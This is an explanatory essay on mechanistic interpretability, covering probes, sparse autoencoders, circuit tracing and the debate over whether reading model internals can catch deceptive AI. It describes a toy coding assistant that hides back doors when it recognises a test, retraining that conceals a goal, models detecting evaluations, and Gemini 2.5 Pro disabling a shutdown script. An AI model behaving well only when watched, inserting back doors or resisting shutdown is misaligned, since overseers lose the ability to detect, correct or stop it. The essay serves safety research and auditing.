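# Near-term uses and long-term promise of mechanistic interpretability

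## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it is expected to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine and alter the network's internal parts, for example to find out why a model misbehaved or to check whether it recognised that it was taking a test. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers also have the larger aim of detecting whether a very capable AI system is deceiving people, even when nobody could tell from its answers.

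Mechanistic interpretability is needed because of how people make neural networks. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors on enormous amounts of data. The trained network works, but it has no design document explaining how.

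Developers have more complete access to a neural network than any biologist has to a cell. They can read every weight, record every intermediate number, rerun the network exactly, and change any number to see what happens. Yet they usually cannot say how the network does a given task, because they lack a higher-level description of what the numbers stand for and what procedure they carry out together.

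Reverse engineering means working back to such a description. A programmer who has only a compiled program can sometimes reconstruct something like its readable source code. Anthropic researchers used this comparison in 2021 in the first explicit definition of the field, according to the history in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the work into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Much of the difficulty has been with the first step, because it is far from obvious what the parts are.

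### Reading an activation and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Real models have thousands of them at each layer, but the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the basic tools with an imaginary network of three neurons, units that each output one number. In the example, researchers feed the network texts about cats, average the activations and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). On a three-dimensional graph, this average is an arrow from the origin and a candidate for the network's "cat direction".

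A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction to detect one property. Suppose a new text produces the activation (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). The probe multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the cat direction and adds the results, an operation called the dot product: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.825. A text about tax law produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), which scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels the first text as being about cats and the second as not. In practice, researchers usually fit the direction and the threshold to labelled examples with and without the property, but the calculation is the same.

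A steering vector is the same kind of direction, but researchers add it to the activation while the model is running. Adding the cat direction to the tax-law activation gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.55), which scores 0.9125 on the probe, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. If the direction does represent cats, the model should start mentioning them in its text about tax law. Subtracting the direction from the cat activation leaves (0.1, 0.1, −0.05), and the model should write less about cats.

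Probing and steering give different kinds of evidence. A successful probe shows a correlation, such as certain numbers in the network going up when the text is about cats. The network might not use that information, or the probe might have picked up something else that was common in the cat examples, such as the style of pet forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that in earlier research on language models, many badly controlled probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from trained representations. Astral Codex Ten points out that even a good cat probe explains very little about how a model answers a hard question in veterinary medicine.

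To learn whether a part matters, researchers have to intervene on it. They can use steering, or they can use ablation, which means setting the part's activation to zero or to its average. They can also use patching, where they run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the French run into the Italian one, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that activation carried information about the country. Interventions can also mislead, since a large enough change puts the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

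### Neurons, features and superposition

The natural first guess is that the parts are neurons, and in image models this is sometimes right. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Their evidence was unusually thorough. When they rotated an image, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also set weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

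The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In 2026, however, some researchers came to doubt that such mixing is typical.

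So researchers switched from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents one concept, and they often model it as a direction, like the cat direction above. A neuron that responds to only one concept is a special case, where the feature's direction runs along that neuron's axis.

According to the superposition hypothesis, features fail to line up with neurons because a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Only three directions can be at right angles to each other in three dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to compress five features, x, into two numbers, h = Wx,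 and then recover them with x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored more than two, so their directions could not all be at right angles.

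Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour, which an offset of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes. If two features are active at once, their false readings can add up and exceed the offset, so the arrangement is useful only when features are rarely active together. Elhage and her coauthors said it was very unclear what generalises from their toy models to real networks.

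Bricken and colleagues found that neurons could stay polysemantic even in networks trained without superposition, because a language model often gets a lower training loss by representing several features ambiguously than by representing one cleanly and ignoring the rest. So they turned to separating a network's features after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the plain version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their starting point, it comes down to three formulas (with the symbols simplified here):

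Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The activation is x, and z is a much longer list that gives the strength of each feature. To compute z, the encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x, multiplies by the matrix E, adds a second offset c and sets negative results to zero. Each row of E therefore works much like a linear probe for one feature, and c sets the probe's threshold. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results and adds b to get the reconstruction x̂.

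Training then adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The rest is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. In the cat example, the activation is (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). Ignoring the offsets, the cat feature alone, at strength 1, gives a reconstruction of (0.8, 0, 0.35) and a squared error of 0.0225. A second feature pointing exactly along the remainder, at strength 0.15, would bring the error to zero but add 0.15λ to the penalty. This lowers the total loss if λ = 0.1, since the penalty rises by only 0.015, but raises it if λ = 1, so the second feature then stays off.

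As a side effect, the penalty pulls all strengths towards zero, including those of features that belong in the sum. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They also cautioned against judging a dictionary by its loss alone, because an unlimited dictionary could hold a separate entry for every activation and reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions in place of its real activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

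Researchers want a feature to be active only when its concept is present, and to change the model's behaviour in a matching way when it is altered. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for both properties. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a word or piece of a word). The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

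### Circuits and attribution graphs

To explain a behaviour, researchers need both a list of features and the circuit, which is the set of connected internal parts that carries out one computation. Olah and colleagues traced the weights in InceptionV1 and found a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. A well-known circuit in language models, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) find an earlier "A" and the token that followed it, and the model predicts "B".

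Finding circuits like these by hand is slow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) partly automated the search in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a language model's layers of neurons, then substituted it for those layers to get a "replacement model" that computes with features. They then drew attribution graphs, each for a single prompt. A graph's nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. The number on an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target, and the numbers on the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

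One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model correctly completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" hardly shows up, probably because it acts by directing the model's attention, and the method takes attention patterns as given.

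The replacement model is a fairly rough approximation. For a small test model, the best version matched the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but two systems can produce the same output in different ways. So they also altered features in the original model, and the effects generally matched the graph, with some deviations. Each graph also covers only one prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard getting from single cases like these to a model's circuits in general as a central unsolved problem.

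### A short history

Researchers were probing language models by 2016, before the field had its present name. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the work on image-model circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification and which were attracting growing doubts. Several of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. From 2021 they published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series whose stated aim was to turn these models into computer programs that people can understand. One suspected obstacle was superposition, which Olah and colleagues had proposed in 2020 to explain polysemantic neurons and which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in toy models in September 2022.

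Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a solution to this problem. Bricken and coauthors applied them in October 2023 to a tiny model with 512 neurons, and by mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had applied them to commercial models. Later results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

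Circuit tracing came out in March 2025, and two months later Anthropic released tools that let outsiders draw attribution graphs for openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By then the field's goals were shifting. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving chosen safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar move at Anthropic. The older tools remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders valuable.

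### What counts as a success, and a success at what

How well the field has done depends partly on how it is defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a narrow technical definition that requires mechanistic work to uncover causal mechanisms inside the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives a strict version, which requires an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, make testable predictions and trace a step-by-step causal chain. Some researchers also require the whole chain from input to output, which would exclude even the induction head. The broad technical definition includes any study of a model's internals.

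The choice between a broad and a narrow definition matters most for linear probes. They are older than the field, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often class them as mechanistic. Suppose a company uses a probe to catch its model lying. Under the broad definition, this shows that mechanistic interpretability is useful, but under the narrow one it doesn't, because the probe is a simple classifier that doesn't explain the model's mechanism. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about the field's record.

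Discussions of the field also often confuse being useful with giving assurance. Interpretability is useful now if looking inside a model helps with some current task. This is fairly easy to test by comparing it with the best method that doesn't use the model's internals. Partial understanding can be enough, since a probe that reliably flags trouble is worth having even if nobody knows why it works. Lindsey mostly argues that interpretability is useful in this sense. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators of real incidents want to know what a model was computing when it acted.

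The claim of future assurance is that interpretability will one day justify trusting a model, perhaps one more capable than the people checking it. That requires much more than near-term uses do, because the checkers would need grounds for believing they had missed nothing important. Finding a feature for deception doesn't show that a model deceives anyone, since a model can represent lies without telling any, as Templeton and colleagues warned about their own results. Failing to find one is even less conclusive. Their autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in activations at one layer of one model, and a dangerous computation could be in the remainder or in another layer. A method with these gaps can still be a good debugging tool.

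## The case for full understanding as a check on deceptive models

The hope that interpretability will one day justify trusting a model rests on an argument about deception. The worry is about a model that behaves well during checks because passing them serves some other goal, and that would behave differently if nobody were checking. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to accept the argument and now rejects its conclusion, but Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, still calls the reasoning simple and compelling. It runs roughly like this:

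1. Behaviour in tests cannot separate an honest model from one that behaves well only when watched.
2. The two models would act differently in some situation, so the difference must lie in their internals.
3. A sufficiently complete reading of the internals could reveal the difference.
4. So people who need to know which model they have should learn to read the internals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the premise about behaviour in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but nobody would rely on them. There is also some evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests as tests.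 When researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it believe the situation was real, it behaved worse. Reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) helps only if the model writes down the important part, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models could without writing out its reasoning.

Still, "cannot" is too strong for today's models, which recognise only some tests. Nanda lists several ways to make behavioural tests harder to game, such as asking the same question of many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, or editing the chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested. The premise is a prediction that such methods will fail as models get better at detecting them.

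The premise about internals is close to a truism. Apart from some randomness in choosing words, a network's output depends only on its weights and its input, so two networks that would respond differently to the same input must have different weights. But if a model has a plan that starts only after a certain date, its activations may look ordinary in any test before then. An auditor would have to work out the model's future behavior from its weights, which is harder than recording its activations during a test.

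That leaves the premise that people could read the internals completely enough, and most of the dispute is about this one.

### Listing features instead of inputs

Chris Olah, who named the field, described the goal in an informal essay. For safety, writes Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, people want to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally supports a much weaker kind of claim, about average performance on inputs like those already tried:

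Average claim: over inputs of the usual kind, the model rarely lies.

Safety claim: for every possible input, the model does not deliberately lie.

A million tests without a lie would be good evidence that a model is honest on average. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in n random trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is three in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 3,000 lies. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, an assumption that fails if the model can tell the two apart. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

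A model's features make a much shorter list, perhaps millions or billions of entries. The same features and the connections between them produce all of the model's behaviour, including on inputs that nobody has tried. So if researchers had the complete list, they could replace a claim about every input with a claim about every feature. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022, calling it "enumerative safety". They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for, since an auditor checking the complete list would find them anyway.

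Superposition gets in the way, because going through the neurons one by one would not produce the list. Researchers have two basic options, besides mixtures of the two. They can train models that don't use superposition, which Elhage and coauthors expected to cost a lot of performance, or they can recover the features afterwards, as sparse autoencoders try to do. A dictionary recovered afterwards has no natural end, because nobody knows how many features the model has. (If Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, is right that about 90% of neurons in one recent model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, going through the neurons may be more promising than it looked, though Zvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), thought that excitement over the result had gone too far.)

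The plan also assumes that a model is made of features. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes the idea that the network computes with a set of basic directions from the idea that each direction stands for something people can understand. A complete catalogue would describe the whole model in human terms only if both were true, and the network could easily have basic directions that mean little to anyone.

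Elhage and coauthors had in mind a subtle claim, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They didn't expect to find that a model has no deception feature at all, even with a complete list of its features. To establish the subtler claim, auditors need to know how the features connect as well as what they are.

Olah objects to skipping the catalogue and looking for deception directly because it is very easy to find what you are looking for in a neural network. Suppose researchers train a probe to find a dog-head detector in an image model. The probe may succeed one layer too early, where the network has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog's head very well. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that this layer contains a dog-head detector. A deception probe could go wrong in the same way. Olah wants to start from small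 circuits, where a statement about what the circuit does can be close to a matter of mathematics, and build larger claims on top of them. This is similar to how programmers rarely think in machine code but can go down to it when they need to check something.

### Finding one fault and ruling out all of them

It is much easier to show that a model has a hidden goal than to show that it doesn't. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) reflects this difference in its ranking of eight levels of transparency. The lowest is "best-case" transparency, where tools sometimes reveal what is happening inside a trained model. The highest is "worst-case" transparency for deceptive models, where the tools must miss nothing important and keep working even when training pushes against them.

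Imagine a coding assistant whose hidden goal is to put back doors, secret ways in, into the software it writes. Suppose that it does this with three features. Feature g has strength 1 whenever there is an opportunity to add a back door. Feature t has strength 1 if the model recognises a test, and 0 otherwise. Feature b makes the model write the back door, and its strength is

b = ReLU(g − 2t)

When the model recognises a test, g − 2t is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the model writes clean code. In real use, b is 1 and the model inserts the back door.

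Suppose the auditors have a dictionary that contains 60% of the model's features, and that seeing any one of these three would make them suspicious. If each feature has an independent 60% chance of being in the dictionary, the auditors have a 1 − 0.4³ = 94% chance of seeing at least one. Once they have traced the connections, they can set t to zero during a test and see the back door appear. They can therefore confirm the back door without understanding most of the model.

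Suppose instead that they search and find nothing. If they started out thinking there was a 10% chance of such a mechanism, the clean search lowers it to about 0.7%. That is real evidence, which people who dismiss partial understanding tend to forget. But the figure assumes that the gaps in the dictionary are random. If the three features are so similar that the dictionary contains either all of them or none, the chance of detecting the mechanism is only 60%, and the remaining risk is about 4%. If the mechanism lies entirely in the dictionary's gaps, perhaps because training removed the versions that auditors could see, the risk is still 10%. To know which figure to believe, the auditors would have to know something about the part of the model that the dictionary doesn't cover.

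Researchers would also have to recognise deception in the parts of the model they can read. A model that reviews code for security flaws needs a feature that represents back doors, so finding that feature doesn't prove the model is deceptive. Researchers would have to trace what the feature affects, and a model with ten million features has up to 10¹⁴ ordered pairs of features to check. A harmful plan could also come from many small rules that each look sensible, rather than being stored in one suspicious place.

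Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reader suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. In the example, a version of the assistant without feature b could not add the back door. However, no existing explanation covers anything close to that share of a model. Another commenter doubted that "understood" features are as safe as they sound, because their exact strengths could carry extra information. A feature labelled "indentation" might have strength 0.70 in tests and 0.71 in real use, and later layers could respond to the difference.

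Difficulties like these are a large part of why Nanda gave up the argument. Nanda now expects that, without a major breakthrough, neither behavioural tests nor interpretability will provide highly reliable safeguards against systems much smarter than people. On this view, the original argument is flawed because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

### What a complete reading would allow

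If researchers managed to read the coding assistant completely, they could detect the deception while all of its visible behaviour was still good, and show other people what they had found. Amodei considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. Without it, he argues, the public has only theoretical arguments about power-seeking AI, which some people find thoroughly convincing and others laughable.

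Developers could also verify a model before deploying it. Amodei expects formal internal examinations to become a key part of testing the most capable models, for example those that reach AI Safety Level 4, one of the risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy. The strongest result would be a justified claim that the model has no back-door mechanism, which would require understanding nearly all of its internals.

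A complete reading would also show whether training had changed a goal or only hidden it. Suppose the assistant fails to recognise one test and adds a back door, and its developers train it until it stops adding them in tests. Gradient descent could cut the connection from g to b, which would remove the problem. It could also make t respond to more kinds of test, which would make the problem harder to find. Both changes would produce the same test results, but a complete reading of the weights would tell them apart. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) compares this use to the tools that show programmers what has changed between two versions of a file, which are useful when something has gone wrong and nobody knows where to look.

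Finally, researchers could predict what the model would do in situations they can't stage. Nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it really controls a company's servers, but with the formula above an auditor can set t to 0 and calculate the result. Amodei compares this to opening a clockwork watch that still ticks normally and finding the worn part that will stop it next month. This only works if the explanation also holds for inputs other than the ones researchers used to find it. Elhage and colleagues considered the shortcut of explaining a model separately on each narrow kind of input, but judged that this probably wouldn't be enough for claims about safety.

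### Amodei's brain scan and its dates

Amodei's goal is less strict than Olah's. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would alternate between scanning and training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

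The scan is supposed to be independent of the training. Amodei compares it to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance accurately. A developer who trained a model directly to produce good scans might get a model that scans well but is no safer. Retraining and rescanning until a model passes can cause the same problem more slowly. Suppose that a scan misses one bad model in ten. If every retraining produces another bad model, there is a 65% chance that one of them passes within ten rounds. Amodei therefore recommends using the scan sparingly on important models. This is hard to reconcile with using it as an everyday debugging tool, unless developers keep some of their methods in reserve.

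In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. Both dates are for finding faults, which falls well short of guaranteeing that a model will never lie.

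Amodei also thought that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. In the essay, he therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He also proposed restricting chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use some of it to work on interpretability. By December 2026, just before the target year, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus from full understanding to work that Lindsey expects to help with safety within 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

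### Gao's case for persisting

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's sparse autoencoders, thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to make this move. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons for pursuing full understanding even when less ambitious work produces useful results sooner.

One argument for full understanding is that it makes it easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour, including the explanation that a model is scheming. Gao compares two ways of fixing a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values and slowly work out what the program is doing, though the conclusion may be wrong, or open a debugger, which shows the program's state step by step, and discover several false assumptions at once.

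The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Similarly, developers who don't know why an alignment method works are less likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break it.

Gao also disputes the idea that progress in ambitious work can't be measured. Researchers can write down an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict how strongly the feature activates, replace the real values in the model with the predictions and see how much worse the model performs. They can test a circuit by scrambling everything the circuit supposedly doesn't use. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has good targets but is far from reaching them, and wants researchers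 to work up to them from weaker tests.

Researchers have made some progress. In 2022, they explained how a language model predicts that "Mary" should come next in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and it didn't cover the layers of neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, as Gao partly concedes, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while the older work took an existing model as it was. Gao's proposed next step is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might help researchers learn how to do the same for GPT-2. Full understanding of the models of 2026 is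 still a very long way off.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter on Gao's post who likes most of the research but dislikes the goal. The commenter argued that models take in more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. Aiming only to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, doesn't avoid the problem, because to be sure of one answer a person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which requires dealing with all the detail again. Good approximate arguments might be enough, but the commenter found it hard to see what would then separate the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one. The objection seems right about certainty. It is less damaging to Gao's two reasons, since a debugger is useful even to people who will never understand the entire program.

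Another commenter defended the ambitious programme for what it could eventually achieve. If developers keep adjusting a model until a warning signal disappears, the problem may remain without triggering the signal. Researchers who understand where the signal comes from would have a better chance of fixing the cause. They might also be harder to fool, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

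### What the case does not claim

This argument does not assume that today's models are scheming. Amodei argues that the risk of dangerous misalignment is real and serious enough to check for, but rejects the view that such misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Amodei also treats interpretability as one of four defences, alongside better training, monitoring of models in use, and coordination between companies and governments. Nanda originally argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, then corrected the post after noticing that Amodei's essay does not make so strong a claim.

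The advocates don't promise success either. Olah calls the plan to list every feature vague and highly speculative, Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", and Goodfire, whose business depends on the answer, admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain. They argue that the payoff would be large enough to justify the attempt.

It is also unclear whether people or AI systems would read the features. Olah hopes that features fall into families, as curve detectors do by angle, so that people can navigate a huge list of them as they would a large database. He accepts that AI systems may have to read the list if people can't, but would rather avoid this because people would then have to trust one AI system to check another, and the check would be more likely to fail in the same cases as the other safeguards.

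## The case for solving present safety problems first

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Under what Nanda, Smith and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, they start from a safety problem that could matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Then they look for a version of the problem that they can study in today's models, and use whatever method works, whether or not it involves the model's internals. They concede that this may be giving up in a strictly technical sense, but they don't think that making AGI go well requires near-complete reverse-engineering.

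### Why DeepMind's team changed its aim

The team had seen partial understanding produce useful results while near-complete understanding stayed far out of reach. It thinks that a network has some fairly legible structure, which accounts for the main drivers of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also help its performance. It believes the field's successes have come from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. The tail contains more than noise, since larger sparse autoencoders pick up new concepts in what smaller ones left over as error. The team wants to find out how much it can do with the legible part, and accepts that its explanations will be incomplete.

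Incomplete explanations can't support a claim like "this model will never lie". According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nanda still worries about this in Cammarata's work on neurons, because a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

So the team picks problems that don't need a guarantee. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's researchers imagine a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers need a fix either way, but if the model was scheming rather than confused, they should also sound the alarm and fix the cause thoroughly. To tell which it was, investigators only need enough evidence about one incident. The researchers call this "narrow incrimination", as distinct from proving a whole model innocent. It is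 the easier half of the back-door example, where auditors could confirm a fault without understanding most of the model. Such evidence could also be the "smoking gun" that Amodei hopes for. The researchers add that it would be valuable even to people who want AI development to pause, because it would help others react properly to a warning.

Models had also become better subjects for this work. Safety researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of this. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers made it less aware of being tested by subtracting a steering vector, which did not require reverse-engineering the model.

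The team admits that its programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability any more. It now steers models, which uses their internals but doesn't have to explain anything, and reads chains of thought, which can explain a behaviour without examining the internals. Its record is therefore harder to use in arguments about the field, since some of its best results would count against the need for white-box methods.

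### From a final goal to a proxy task

Work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 convinced the team that it needed better feedback. For about six months, it concentrated on measures such as how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody expected it, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team learned much more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but they mostly did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

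A focused project now starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help AGI go well. From this, researchers choose a "North Star", an important goal that they usually can't test directly because it concerns future models. They then choose a proxy task, which stands in for the North Star and can be measured on today's models.

If developers want to use a powerful model that might deceive them, the North Star could be a detector that catches its strategic deception, and the proxy task could be to catch a current model's lies in situations unlike those used to build the detector. Before starting, the researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. A detector that reacts only when the model writes something like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a careless test but miss the lies that matter. If the test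 has that flaw, they need a different one, perhaps one that includes lies the model doesn't announce. The team expects to keep revising its proxy tasks, because a measure tends to become less informative once people work hard to score well on it.

A proxy task can also imitate future conditions. People may one day have to interpret a model whose answers they can't judge for themselves. To practise, researchers can study a current model without looking at its outputs, showing them only to a weaker model. Another kind of proxy task simply tests understanding. Researchers use their hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, then check whether they were right.

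In applied interpretability, a company might want a monitor for misuse of its current product and would be satisfied once it worked, but the DeepMind team would treat the same monitor mainly as a way to learn which methods work.

Gao's worry that future AI may be very different from today's applies especially to proxy tasks, because the approach relies on today's models resembling future ones. The team replies that the same objection applies to nearly all experimental safety research, including much mechanistic interpretability work. The team also expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models.

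The team concedes one important gap. Future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave nothing for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds it hard to study productively because nobody knows what those models will look like. A programme that requires a good proxy task will tend to postpone problems like this, even when they are important.

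### The shutdown investigation

Nanda, Smith and colleagues make it a rule to try the simplest method first. They think that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are too fond of sophisticated techniques, and they recommend spending a few days on prompting, probes and steering before trying anything more elaborate. Another simple method is the prefill attack, in which researchers start the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let the model continue. More complex methods have more settings to choose and more places for bugs, and experiments on the largest models are already slow and expensive. What counts as simple depends on the team, so researchers who already have the tools to draw attribution graphs should use them routinely.

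Their main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared to resist being shut down. The model worked at a computer's command line, solving math problems and running a command called next_task to get each new one. It was warned that it would shut down if it asked for another problem before finishing them all. The shutdown script was on the same computer, and the model was able to disable it and sometimes did. Models in this setting sometimes resisted even when directly asked to allow the shutdown.

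This looks like the behaviour that people who worry about power-seeking AI have predicted. A model with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't finish its work if someone switches it off. The team wanted to know whether this reason explained the behaviour or whether there was a more innocent explanation.

White-box methods would have been expensive on a model of this size, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model seemed confused about which of its instructions took priority. It had been told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but it couldn't do both, and sometimes it put the problems first.

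The model's written reasoning might have been misleading, so the researchers also tested the explanation that it resisted shutdown because it didn't know which instruction took priority. They changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took absolute precedence over everything else, and Gemini then complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without examining any of the model's activations.

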